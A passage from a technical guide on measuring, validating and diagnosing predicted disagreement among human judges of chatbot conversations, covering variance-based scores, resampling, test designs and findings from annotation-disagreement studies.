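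This suggests that some texts divide people more than others, but 3.1 percent is not a direct estimate of severity, because the measure ignores whether a reviewer was above or below the average. And when an application has only two reviewers, both are always equally far from their average, which exaggerates how much the distances depend on the application. The evidence from LLM-Rubric is also mixed. In the experiment with the judges' real answers to the other eight questions, correcting for each judge's use of the scale removed most of the extra error from dropping the judge-specific weights, but restored only a third to a half of the lost correlation. It is therefore worth comparing the variance of the severities with the average adjusted spread before deciding to rewrite anything.

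Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, dispute that stable pattern noise is noise. They call it a person's judgement policy, and argue that differences in policy often reflect "honest differences of opinion". The same objection applies to the adjusted spread, since a high value shows that the model expects unusual disagreement but not that anybody has made a mistake.

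The names can also mislead, because researchers use them for different calculations. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) calculate level noise as the standard deviation of people's average labels, which is close to the definition here. But neither of their two formulas for pattern noise is the average adjusted spread. One is the standard deviation of the average label for each item. As they point out, this is about 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. The other measures how much disagreement varies from item to item, so it gives 0 if every item divides people equally.

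### Comparing two judges, and answers without an order

The between-judge spread describes a whole pool of judges, so one dissenter can almost disappear. If 23 judges would certainly give a text a 4 and one would certainly give it a 1, the spread is only 0.36, compared with 2.25 for an even split. Appendix K speaks of two judges disagreeing, and an organisation may want to find such pairs. The expected squared gap between the ratings of judges a and b is:

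σₐ² + σ_b² + (μₐ − μ_b)²

Subtracting the pair's usual gap from μₐ − μ_b before squaring accounts for differences in severity. The formula assumes that, given the model's predictions, Ana's rating gives no further information about Carla's. With 24 judges there are 276 pairs, so the largest gap for any text is probably due in part to prediction error. It therefore makes sense to look for pairs or groups who are far apart on several texts.

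The probability that two judges choose different answers is one minus the probability that they match:

1 − Σ p̂ₐ(y) · p̂_b(y)

where the sum runs over the allowed answers. This treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 4. It also counts uncertainty as disagreement. If the model gives both judges a 25 percent chance of each of four answers, they have a 75 percent chance of differing, although the model has found no difference between them.

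Some answers have no order at all, such as the "treats", "causes" and "side effect" labels from the medical sentences, so a mean would be meaningless. Entropy, which Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, describe as the common choice for such labels, measures uncertainty without using distances between answers:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

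Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. The entropy of the judges' average distribution reflects both disagreement between judges and each judge's own uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual distributions leaves only the part that comes from differences between judges.

| Measure | Text 1: both judges uncertain | Text 2: certain and opposite | When to use it |
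|---|---|---|---|
| Raw between-judge spread | 0 | 2.25 | Ranking texts by disagreement across a pool of about equally severe judges |
| Expected squared gap | 4.5 | 9 | Predicting how far apart two particular judges will be |
| Probability of different answers | 0.5 | 1 | Any mismatch matters, for instance because a third judge must settle it |
| Entropy left after subtraction | 0 | 1 | Answers have no meaningful order |

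The adjusted spread is usually the best choice for repairing a question with ordered answers, because judges are rarely equally severe. The entropy measure has no equally simple correction for severity, so someone should check whether the texts at the top of the list are there because one judge favors a particular label.

Numbered answers do not always form a scale. In LLM-Rubric's question about the number of exchanges, 1 means fewer would have been enough, 2 means more were needed, and 3 means the number was reasonable. Variance would treat "fewer" and "reasonable" as the furthest apart, although the opposites are "fewer" and "more". Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that swapping 2 and 3 would fix it. Even when the answers are in the right order, variance assumes they are evenly spaced, with 1 as far from 2 as 3 is from 4.

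Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an Opposition Index for finding two opposing camps:

2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

where the three terms are the shares of ratings at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. It is 1 when half of the ratings are low and half are high, and 0 when one end is empty. Applied to pooled predictions, it would be 1 for both Text 1 and Text 2. To find controversial texts, it is better to count how many judges have low, middling or high predicted means, after adjusting for severity.

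### What distorts the score

Sharing information between judges, or stopping training early, can make their predictions too similar. Suppose Carla's true average on a text is 1 and Ana's is 4, and the model moves both predictions halfway towards 2.5, to 1.75 and 3.25. This halves the gap but cuts the between-judge spread by three-quarters, from 2.25 to 0.56. Predictions for judges with the fewest ratings usually move furthest, so texts that divide the judges with the most ratings get relatively higher scores.

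Zhang and Çöltekin found a similar compression in models that predicted disagreement from offensive, hateful and toxic comments without information about the judges. Predicted variances clustered in the middle, and comments with an actual Opposition Index near 1 had a predicted index of about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in training, that some extreme splits were accidental, and that others depended on the judges rather than the text. Such a score is more reliable for ranking texts than for estimating how much people will disagree.

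The within-judge spread is hard to interpret because it mixes the model's lack of information with the judge's own inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers assessed job applicants. The correlation between a manager's judgements and the best prediction from 66 facts about each case ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The researchers treat the shortfall from a perfect correlation as inconsistency. They approximate the correlation between two people's ratings as the similarity of their policies multiplied by the consistency of each person, so the ratings of two managers with identical policies and consistencies of 0.70 would correlate at only 0.49. But a manager who responded reliably to something outside the 66 facts would also look inconsistent.

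People who find several answers reasonable still have to choose one, which is another source of variation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models the effect of this forced choice separately from rating errors and real differences in interpretation.

Repeated ratings can partly separate these causes. An organisation could ask Ana to rate some texts again after a few weeks, when she has forgotten her first answers. Half the average squared difference between her two ratings estimates the variance due to inconsistency. If she changes her rating by one point on half of the texts, the estimate is 0.25. If her average predicted variance is 0.65 and the model is well calibrated for her, about 0.4 is due to information the model lacks. Better questions to the language model might reduce the 0.4, but not the 0.25.

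Missing information can also hide a controversy. If the language model's answers don't reflect the reason Ana and Carla disagree, the network may predict a wide distribution around the same mean for both judges, as in Text 1, even though their real ratings would look like Text 2. A low between-judge spread is therefore weak evidence of agreement when the within-judge spread is high.

Finally, the predictions for all judges depend on the same answers from the same language model, so one misreading can affect every prediction. Hashemi and colleagues expect the errors to be positively correlated across judges. If a misreading raises every predicted rating equally, the spread between judges does not change, but judges can give the same quality different weights. In the earlier example, conciseness raised Ana's predicted rating by 0.1 and Carla's by 1.1, so wrongly describing a conversation as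 concise would shift the gap between them by a full point. Correlated errors also affect the expected squared gap. For Text 1, it is 4.5 if the judges' ratings are independent, but 0 if the judges would always choose the same answer. Because the predictions can share errors, 24 similar predictions are much weaker evidence of consensus than 24 real ratings.

### Resampling the judges

With a small pool, a text's position in the ranking may depend on one or two people. Resampling shows how much:

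1. Draw as many judges as there are in the pool, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the adjusted spread of every text with these judges, and rank the texts.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and record how often each text is among the top 20, or whatever number the organisation plans to review.

When one judge out of 24 disagrees with all the others about a text, that judge is missing from about 36 percent of the resampled pools, and the predicted disagreement disappears in those pools. A text that divides the judges evenly keeps a high score in almost every resampled pool. The lone dissenter may still have noticed a real problem, but the evidence comes from a single person's predictions.

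Hashemi and colleagues suggest putting uncertainty bands around average scores by resampling both judges and texts and drawing individual ratings from the predicted distributions. For the between-judge spread, it is better to use the predicted means, because drawing ratings would bring back the uncertainty that the decomposition removed. Ana and Carla, for example, would appear to disagree about Text 1 half of the time.

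Resampling cannot make up for a very small pool of judges. With three judges, one draw in nine contains the same person three times and has a spread of zero. Resampling also cannot represent people outside the pool. Dong and colleagues make the same point about their simulated raters, whose rankings were stable across smaller samples from a fixed set. If the judges in the pool are the only people who will use the rubric, there is no wider group to represent, but the model may still predict their ratings wrongly. Retraining it on resampled ratings and recalculating the scores each time gives some idea of that uncertainty. This takes little computation with a network as small as LLM-Rubric's, because the language model does not have to be run again.

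### Choosing which texts to review

An organisation can review every text that scores above a fixed cut-off, or a set number of the highest-scoring texts. A cut-off suits decisions about individual texts, such as whether to pay for another judge, because the decision does not depend on what else is in the batch. It also allows the number of controversial texts to vary from month to month.

The cut-off should be based on the smallest disagreement that would matter. If a pool divides evenly into two camps g points apart after adjustment, the adjusted spread is g²/4, so a two-point gap corresponds to a cut-off of 1. But if the model halves the differences between judges, the same gap will produce a score of only 0.25, and the text will fall below the cut-off. The organisation should therefore set the cut-off using texts with real ratings. It should also check the cut-off again whenever the model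 changes, because retraining can change the scores.

A quota depends only on how the texts are ranked, so it still works if the model understates every disagreement by the same proportion. It can also be set to fit the reviewer's time. If reading a text and discussing it with the judges takes 15 minutes, a reviewer with five hours can cover 20. But a quota of 20 selects 20 texts even when none is controversial, and leaves out at least 40 controversial texts when there are 60.

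A quota is usually more practical for repairing a rubric, since a few clear examples may be enough to reveal a badly worded question. It makes sense to start with the texts in the quota that stay near the top in most of the resampled pools. Texts with a high within-judge spread belong on a separate list, because they may require asking the language model a different question.

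## Testing whether predicted disagreement matches real disagreement

A disagreement score is a prediction, so an organisation should check whether its judges actually disagree on the texts with high scores. This check requires many more ratings per text than most datasets have.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an organisation has 250 conversations that played no part in training the model, and 24 judges. The test could go like this:

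1. Predict how every judge would rate every conversation, and rank the conversations by adjusted spread.
2. Take the top 20, and choose another 20 at random from the remaining 230.
3. Shuffle the 40 conversations and ask all 24 judges to rate them, without revealing which ones the model flagged.
4. Subtract each judge's usual severity from their ratings, and calculate the variance of the adjusted ratings for each conversation.
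5. Count how many conversations in each group have a variance above a limit that the organisation set in advance.

This takes 960 ratings, or 40 per judge, which is manageable for a single question.

Suppose 12 of the top 20 conversations exceed the limit, compared with 4 of the random 20. The hit rate is then 60 percent for flagged conversations and 20 percent for the others. The random group matters because a badly worded question might divide the judges on 60 percent of all conversations, in which case the ranking would be useless. It also lets us estimate how many conversations the ranking missed. If 20 percent of the 230 unflagged conversations divide the judges, the ranking missed 46 of about 58. Missing them matters less for repairing a question than for deciding which conversations need another judge. These figures are rough. With 12 hits out of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly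 be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

Researchers more often report the correlation between predicted and observed variance. This uses the whole range of texts, but it can be fairly high even when the model does badly on the top-ranked texts, which are the ones the reviewer will read. It should also be computed on a random sample, because adding the 20 highest-scoring texts would inflate it.

Neither measure separates controversial texts from difficult ones. Each judge rates each text only once, so the observed variance includes both differences between judges and each judge's own inconsistency. Checking which judge gave the higher rating helps separate the two. If the model predicts that Carla's rating of a conversation will be well below Ana's after adjusting both for severity, it usually should be. If the ratings of the flagged texts are widely spread but the model predicts their order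 correctly only half the time, it has probably found difficult texts.

### Why three ratings per text are too few

A variance calculated from a few ratings is itself very uncertain. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the standard error of a variance estimated from n ratings is:

σ² · √(2 / (n − 1))

The standard error is the typical size of the random error. It is as large as the variance with three ratings, and about a third of the variance with twenty.

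Errors of this size also limit how well any model can appear to perform. Suppose the true variances of the texts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that predicted every true variance perfectly would then have the correlation with observed variance shown in the last column of the table.

| Ratings per text | Standard error, as a share of the variance | Correlation for a perfect model |
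|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and observed disagreement could be close to the highest possible with three ratings per text, but mediocre with twenty. The exact maximum depends on how much the texts really differ.

The same problem arises with ratings from 1 to 4, even though they don't follow a bell curve. If half of a large pool of judges would give a conversation a 1 and half would give it a 4, three judges chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. If only one judge in ten would give it a 1 and the rest a 4, three judges will still split 27 percent of the time. The observed variance is 3 whenever they split, so the variance alone doesn't show whether the pool is evenly divided or has only a few dissenters.

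Datasets with three ratings per text can still show whether flagged texts divide people more on average, because the random errors mostly cancel out across many texts. For 100 texts with similar variances, the standard error of their average variance is a tenth of that variance. But identifying which of the top 20 texts really divide people takes closer to 20 ratings per text.

### Adding information about the raters

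*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) provides an early benchmark. It used the same collection of social media comments as Gordon and colleagues, with five ratings per comment. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict a person's rating from the comment and a description of that person. The description could include demographics, such as age, race and politics, and survey answers, such as whether the person thought toxic comments were a problem. A comment's predicted variance was the variance of the predictions for its five raters.

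The table shows the average absolute error on 5,000 new comments.

| Information about the rater | Error in individual ratings | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the text | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| ID | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Using demographics and survey answers together cut the error in predicted variance by a third. On a separate validation set of 5,000 comments, the same model's error was 0.89, a reduction of just under a quarter, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

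The text-only model was also a weak baseline. It predicted the same rating from every rater for a given comment, so its predicted variance was presumably always zero and its error of 1.16 was the average real variance. Zhang and Çöltekin later predicted variance directly from the text of comments in the same collection, with a mean squared error of about 1.0. Their mean absolute error was therefore at most about 1.0, since it can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error. Their test set was different, but the comparison suggests that some of the improvement came from predicting any disagreement at all, not from information about the raters.

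The weak result for IDs seems to contradict Gordon and colleagues, who found that rater identity helped a lot. The results probably differ because Gordon and colleagues learned an embedding for each rater, while Fleisig and colleagues put an ID in front of the text, where a language model can get little information from it. With demographics and IDs, Fleisig and colleagues had an error of 0.80 in predicting individual ratings, compared with 0.61 for Gordon and colleagues. An organisation should therefore still record who gave each rating.

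A few well-chosen questions may be almost as useful as a long profile. Predictions based only on a rater's race, opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and use of social media had an error in variance of 1.02, about the same as with full demographics. For a rubric on chatbot replies, it might help to ask judges whether they prefer short answers or background explanations.

These results cover disagreement among the five people who rated each comment. Part of the gain comes from descriptions of those five people, so the results do not show how well the model would find comments that divide people in general. This matters less for an organisation with a fixed pool of judges. The model also predicted some of the disagreement within groups. When a comment targeted a particular group, the error in predicting the variance among raters from that group fell from 1.69 to 1.22.

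### Predicting disagreement from the text alone

Zhang and Çöltekin tested models with no information about the raters on three datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was between 0.42 and 0.45 for hate speech posts, which had about 11 ratings each on average. It was between 0.34 and 0.39 for offensive posts, which had about four ratings each, and between 0.29 and 0.31 for toxic comments, most of which had five. The correlation was highest for the dataset with the most ratings per text, as the sampling calculation would suggest. But it was lower for toxic comments than for offensive posts, even though toxic comments had slightly more ratings, so the number of ratings doesn't fully explain the differences. The datasets also differ in content and in the number of allowed answers.

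Another of their results is much weaker than it looks. When they used the predictions only to classify whether raters would disagree at all about a toxic comment, the F1 score was about 0.92. A model that always predicted disagreement would score about the same, because raters disagreed at least slightly about roughly 85 percent of these comments. Some disagreement is normal on a scale with several answers, so the test should count only disagreements large enough to matter.

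The models did worst on the texts that most resemble controversial ones, greatly underestimating splits between two opposing camps, as the previous section described. They could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but had trouble distinguishing moderate from extreme opposition. Ranking texts by predicted disagreement is therefore more useful for leaving out undisputed texts than for finding the most divisive ones.

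One comment criticised men for calling their girlfriends insulting names, and it repeated those names. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some raters respond to the words and others to the writer's intention. A model could detect this conflict from the text alone, but the size of the split depends on how many raters of each kind there are.

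### Predicting individuals or asking a language model

In the 2025 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, teams could predict each annotator's answer, the overall distribution of answers, or both. The top three teams all predicted individual answers first and combined them into a distribution. The competition measured error as the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the winner's error averaged about 0.75 points, compared with 1.17 for always predicting the most common distribution. For paraphrases, rated from −5 to 5, the best result was 0.98, compared with 3.23 for the same baseline.

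Predicting individuals' answers was much harder in the irony dataset. Only the winning team did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer, with an error rate of 28.9 percent against 31.6 percent. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect this was because the dataset had so many annotators. In the paraphrase dataset, the same four people rated everything and explained their answers, and the top teams used those explanations, which most organisations don't collect.

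This is good evidence for building the spread from individual predictions, but the competition did not test whether the methods could find controversial texts. The scores measured how close the predictions were on average, so a team could do well without ranking the most controversial texts first. Every judge in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the methods would work for a new judge.

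A language model can also estimate disagreement without any ratings from the judges. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tried 60 ways to do this on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They mostly asked models to estimate the share of annotators who would give a certain answer. In 95 percent of comparisons, this predicted variance better than repeating the question and counting the model's answers.

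Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chatbot models with reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems with checkable answers. On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models gave better estimates in only 18 percent of comparisons, and making them reason for longer did not reliably help. But asking an ordinary model to think step by step improved its estimates in 70 percent of comparisons on the same kind of text, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause of the reasoning models' poor results. In a sample of answers that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually treated the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account. This is a serious fault for rubric repair, which aims to find guidelines that people apply differently.

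Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than the language models. For hate speech, the best small model's predicted variance correlated at 0.55 with the real variance, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. But for the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the task closest to LLM-Rubric's, the small models' correlations were 0.02 or lower, and the best language model's was 0.23. These correlations may be low partly because each reply had few ratings. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, results for hate speech may not carry over to rating chatbots.

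The helpfulness data also show why one measure is not enough. On replies that strongly divided people, the small models' estimates were closer to the real shares than the language models' were, despite the near-zero correlations. The small models had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for most replies. Such predictions are good guesses when every reply in the test is contested, but they don't help identify which replies are contested.

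### Judges who often disagree with the others

An average error can hide poor predictions for a few unusual judges. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 15 methods on 46 datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave a different answer to the same text. They compared this rate with the error in predicting the annotator's remaining ratings.

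The mean squared error rose by 2.5% of the scale's squared range for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more than others in the same dataset. On a scale from 1 to 4, the squared range is 9, so the increase is about 0.23. If the RMSE for a typical judge is 0.80, it would be about 0.93 for a judge who disagrees one standard deviation more.

A model that predicts unusual judges poorly can miss real disagreement, because those judges create many of the splits. Suppose four of the 24 judges read the conciseness question literally and give a conversation a 1, while the other 20 give it a 4. The between-judge spread is 1.25. If the model has learned mostly from the other judges and predicts a 3 for those four and a 4 for the rest, the predicted spread is only 0.14. The conversation would fall far down the ranking, even though it could reveal an unclear question.

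Surprisingly, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of ratings an annotator had given and the prediction error. More ratings from Carla could still help, because the study compared different people instead of adding or removing ratings for the same person, and people who rate a lot may differ in other ways. Their measure of disagreement also counts every different answer equally, so a judge who is merely strict looks as unusual as one who reads the question differently. Adjusting for severity would correct for the strictness.

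It therefore makes sense to report the error for each judge and to check the test texts where unusual judges disagreed with the rest. If the model regularly fails to predict those disagreements, a good overall hit rate is misleading.

### Whether a panel can stand in for the judges

If language models disagree about the same texts as people do, a panel of them would be a much cheaper way to find controversial texts, because it needs no past ratings from the organisation's judges. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the best evidence that they often do. The researchers took 100 texts and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, and 13 language models answered the questions using the same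 written instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues set aside one researcher's answers and called a text clear if the other two agreed, and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more overall, the models matched that researcher's answers on about 89 percent of clear texts but only 66 percent of ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

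When the two remaining people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the held-out person must agree with one of them, so the held-out answer on an ambiguous text is always the majority answer. The drop therefore means that the models often failed to match even the majority answer, which a coin toss would match half the time.

The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the researchers. When all three researchers agreed, two models drawn at random gave different answers about 8 percent of the time. When the researchers split, the rate rose to about 25 percent in the studies with higher agreement and 24 percent in the others.

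Nakamura and colleagues then ran a test close to the one at the start of this section. They chose from each study the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, and gave them to 165 online workers, each of whom worked on one study. Disagreement among the workers, measured the same way, averaged 24 percent on the texts with the most model agreement and 38 percent on those with the least, where an even split would give 50 percent. These averages don't give a hit rate, but they show that a panel can pick out texts that divide a separate group of people more than usual.

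In two of the studies, subject experts also rated each study's 20 texts. Their agreement fell from 93 percent on texts the models agreed on to 60 percent on texts the models disagreed on, so the disagreement was not just due to a lack of expertise. The online workers' agreement was low on both groups of texts and did not fall on the second. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because each study had only two or three experts and there were only 40 texts in all.

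The variety of models in the panel seems to matter. Nakamura and colleagues also ran each of seven models ten times on the same texts. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 percent of the texts the researchers disagreed on and 11 percent of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2 and 0.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Running a single model repeatedly may therefore give a useful signal or almost none, depending on the model.

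This is evidence that models and people tend to have trouble with the same texts, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the instructions don't cover the case. It doesn't show that a panel of models represents people's views. If seven models answer yes and six answer no, we can't infer that about half of the judges would answer yes, or that any model corresponds to Ana or Carla. A panel could also agree completely on a conversation that divides the judges because some of them value brevity and others value background. The researchers in this study had similar training and were applying definitions, so we can learn little about differences in taste from their disagreements.

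Predicted disagreement matches real disagreement less well for emotion labels, which depend more on personal interpretation. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers from each of four language models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments, then compared the entropy of each model's answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24, while a small model trained on human labels reached 0.47. These correlations concern repeated answers from one model, not disagreement within a panel, and the four models were fairly small. Three of the four also labelled comments as disapproving much more often than people did. If all the members of a panel shared a bias like this, their disagreement would not reveal it.

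An organisation can compare the two approaches by ranking the same held-out texts by panel disagreement and calculating a second hit rate. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, because their disagreement may only reflect poor ability. If the panel finds as many divisive texts as the modelled judges do, it is the cheaper way to choose what to review. Finding out which judges disagree with each other still requires their own ratings, or predictions trained on them.

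## Tracing a split to the text, the judges or the question

Once real ratings confirm that Ana and Carla disagree about the conciseness of the server conversation, the organisation still has to find out why. There are five main possibilities:

- The text is ambiguous or lacks context. The conversation doesn't reveal whether the user is a beginner, so Ana and Carla guess differently.
- The judges have different values or tastes. Ana likes background explanations and Carla finds them tiresome.
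- The question is unclear. Carla thinks a reply "could have been shorter" if she can cut a single word, while Ana counts only real padding.
- The answer scale is faulty. The allowed answers are hard to tell apart, or their numbers misrepresent how far apart two opinions are.
- Somebody made a mistake. Carla skipped a reply, or thought that 1 was the best rating.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* notes that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguous content from disagreement caused by guidelines or annotators. The checks below can therefore suggest which cause is more likely, but they rarely identify the cause on their own.

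### Which causes are common

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers found ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped under sentence meaning, guidelines and annotator behaviour. Of the causes they assigned to these pairs, about 68 percent concerned meaning, 20 percent guidelines and 12 percent behaviour.

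In one pair, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of the 100 annotators, 63 concluded that Sir James finds it absurd, and 35 that this does not follow. The guidelines caused disagreement when the second sentence was a question, because a question can't be true or false and the annotators had no instructions for that case. Given "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose "neither" and 40 chose "contradiction". Annotators also tended to overlook small additions. For example, 97 of 100 accepted a sentence that added "said the report", although the original mentioned no report.

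An ambiguous text can be hard to tell apart from an unclear guideline. In one pair of sentences that Jiang and de Marneffe classified, the first says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal prime minister, and the second says that her husband did. Both could be true if the two men served at different times. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the disagreement to the guidelines, since the instructions could have told annotators whether to assume that both sentences referred to the same prime minister. Similarly, if one more sentence in a rubric would settle the matter for many texts, it makes sense to treat the question as the cause.

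An ambiguity does not always lead to a split, either. In about a quarter of the pairs where a sentence contained a small addition, at least 80 of the 100 people still gave the same answer. So if a controversial text contains an ambiguous phrase, someone should check whether similar phrases appear in texts that nobody disputes.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers a task closer to rating chatbots, in which several people compared two replies to the same request. Their preferences conflicted in 39 percent of comparisons in one dataset and 24 percent in another. The table shows how often the researchers found some of the main causes in samples of these conflicts. A conflict could have several causes.

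| Cause | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53. The errors in the table are the chatbots' errors, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. The figures therefore do not measure how often annotators made mistakes.

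People were choosing the reply they preferred, so their disagreement over length was mostly a matter of taste. But LLM-Rubric's conciseness question is whether the replies could have been shorter, and the rubric's owner could specify what counts. The same disagreement can therefore reflect either taste or unclear wording, depending on the question.

People can also disagree about what caused a split. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same conflicts, their alpha was 0.68 for the first dataset and 0.62 for the second. Jiang and de Marneffe's two trained linguists reached 0.69. Two people should therefore diagnose each split separately and then compare their answers. A difference in length is easy to see, so they may blame it for a split it didn't cause.

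### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. Read the answer scale. Check that the numbers are in a meaningful order and that neighbouring answers are clearly different.
2. Ask the judges to rate the text again without seeing their first answers. If the split disappears, a mistake or inconsistency is the likely cause.
3. See whether the question also divides the judges on other texts. If it doesn't, examine the text. If it does, examine the question.
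4. If the text seems to be the problem, add the context that might be missing and collect new ratings.
5. If the question seems to be the problem, ask the judges to explain what they think it means. If they understand it in the same way but still disagree, they probably have different values or tastes.

### Faulty scales and plain mistakes

The answers to LLM-Rubric's eighth question, about the number of exchanges, are out of order, with 1 for "fewer", 2 for "more" and 3 for "reasonable". The table shows how this distorts the variance.

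| Judges' answers | Variance with the original numbers | Variance after swapping 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half "fewer", half "reasonable" | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half "fewer", half "more" | 0.25 | 1 |
| Half "more", half "reasonable" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A ranking by variance that used the original numbers would put mild disagreements above the most serious ones. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the mistake affects only their results for this question. The form that judges filled in after talking to the chatbot had unnumbered buttons, so the numbering can't have confused them. An organisation with this problem can renumber the answers it already has.

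Even after renumbering, a high number means that the judge wanted a longer conversation, not that the judge was generous. Calculations of a judge's overall severity should therefore exclude this question.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents software for grading texts with language models, includes a similar question about whether a reply is too brief, too verbose or just right. These answers are given the values 0, 0 and 1. This is sensible for scoring quality, but if half of the judges found a reply too brief and half found it too verbose, they would all have a value of 0 and their disagreement would be hidden. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid this problem by measuring agreement on the question with a statistic that ignores the numbers.

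A scale can also have the right order but poorly separated answers. In LLM-Rubric's question about redundancy, a 2 means "some" redundant elements and a 3 means "a few". If judges often split between these two answers and rarely between others, the labels are probably the cause. One test is to merge 2 and 3 and check whether disagreement falls more than it does when merging 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, since merging any two answers reduces disagreement. The question about overall satisfaction has only the numbers 1 to 4 and a note that higher is better, so each judge must decide what a 3 means. Having more answers can also increase disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which fine-grained ratings varied more than the same ratings reduced to two categories.

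Mistakes tend to produce different patterns in the ratings. Xu and Jurgens list tiredness, question order and a wish to finish quickly among the things that change people's answers, so it helps to check whether a judge disagrees more towards the end of a session. If Carla's conciseness ratings fall where everyone else's rise, but her other ratings follow theirs, she may have read the conciseness scale backwards.

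A trained model could learn that Carla reverses a scale, because she does it every time, but it can't predict that she will skip a reply on a particular afternoon. Isolated mistakes therefore often explain splits that appear only in the real ratings, but are unlikely to explain splits that the model predicted.

### One odd text or a troublesome question

To score a whole question, we can average its adjusted spread over many texts. The average alone can mislead, as these invented scores for four conversations show:

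| Question | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conversation A causes nearly all the disagreement about naturalness, so the first step is to read it. Perhaps the chatbot makes a joke that some judges find charming and others robotic. No single conversation explains the disagreement about conciseness, so the wording of the question is the more likely cause. The median disagreement is 0.05 for naturalness and 0.25 for conciseness, so reporting it next to the average makes this difference easy to see.

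The texts should be a random sample. If the organisation averages only over texts that it flagged for disagreement about conciseness, the conciseness question will seem unclear even if it is clear.

It also matters which judge gives the lower rating. With two judges, a spread of 0.25 means their adjusted ratings are one point apart. If Carla is lower on all four conversations, she probably has a stricter idea of what counts as concise. If Carla is lower on two and Ana on the other two, they may be responding to different things. Perhaps Carla objects to background explanations and Ana to repeated greetings, and the question doesn't mention either. An unclear question could produce either pattern, but knowing which one occurred helps in deciding what to ask the judges.

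Comparing questions requires good predictions for each, but the network may learn some questions better than others. If it can't predict how judges differ on a question, that question will get a low disagreement score and look clear. A low score is therefore trustworthy only if the network also predicts individual ratings of that question well.

### Strictness or a different reading

Every judge's predicted mean rating of every text on every question can be written as a sum:

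rating = overall mean + text + judge + question + text × judge + text × question + judge × question + remainder

Each term is a difference between averages. Carla's judge term is the average of all her ratings minus the overall mean. Her judge × question term for conciseness is her average on that question minus the sum of the overall mean, her judge term and the question term for conciseness. The variance of each type of term, called a variance component, measures how much that type contributes to the differences between ratings.

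| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Text | Some conversations are better than others on every question |
| Question | Some questions attract higher ratings |
| Text × question | Conversations have different strengths, such as good sources but long replies |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter about everything |
| Judge × question | Some judges are stricter on particular questions |
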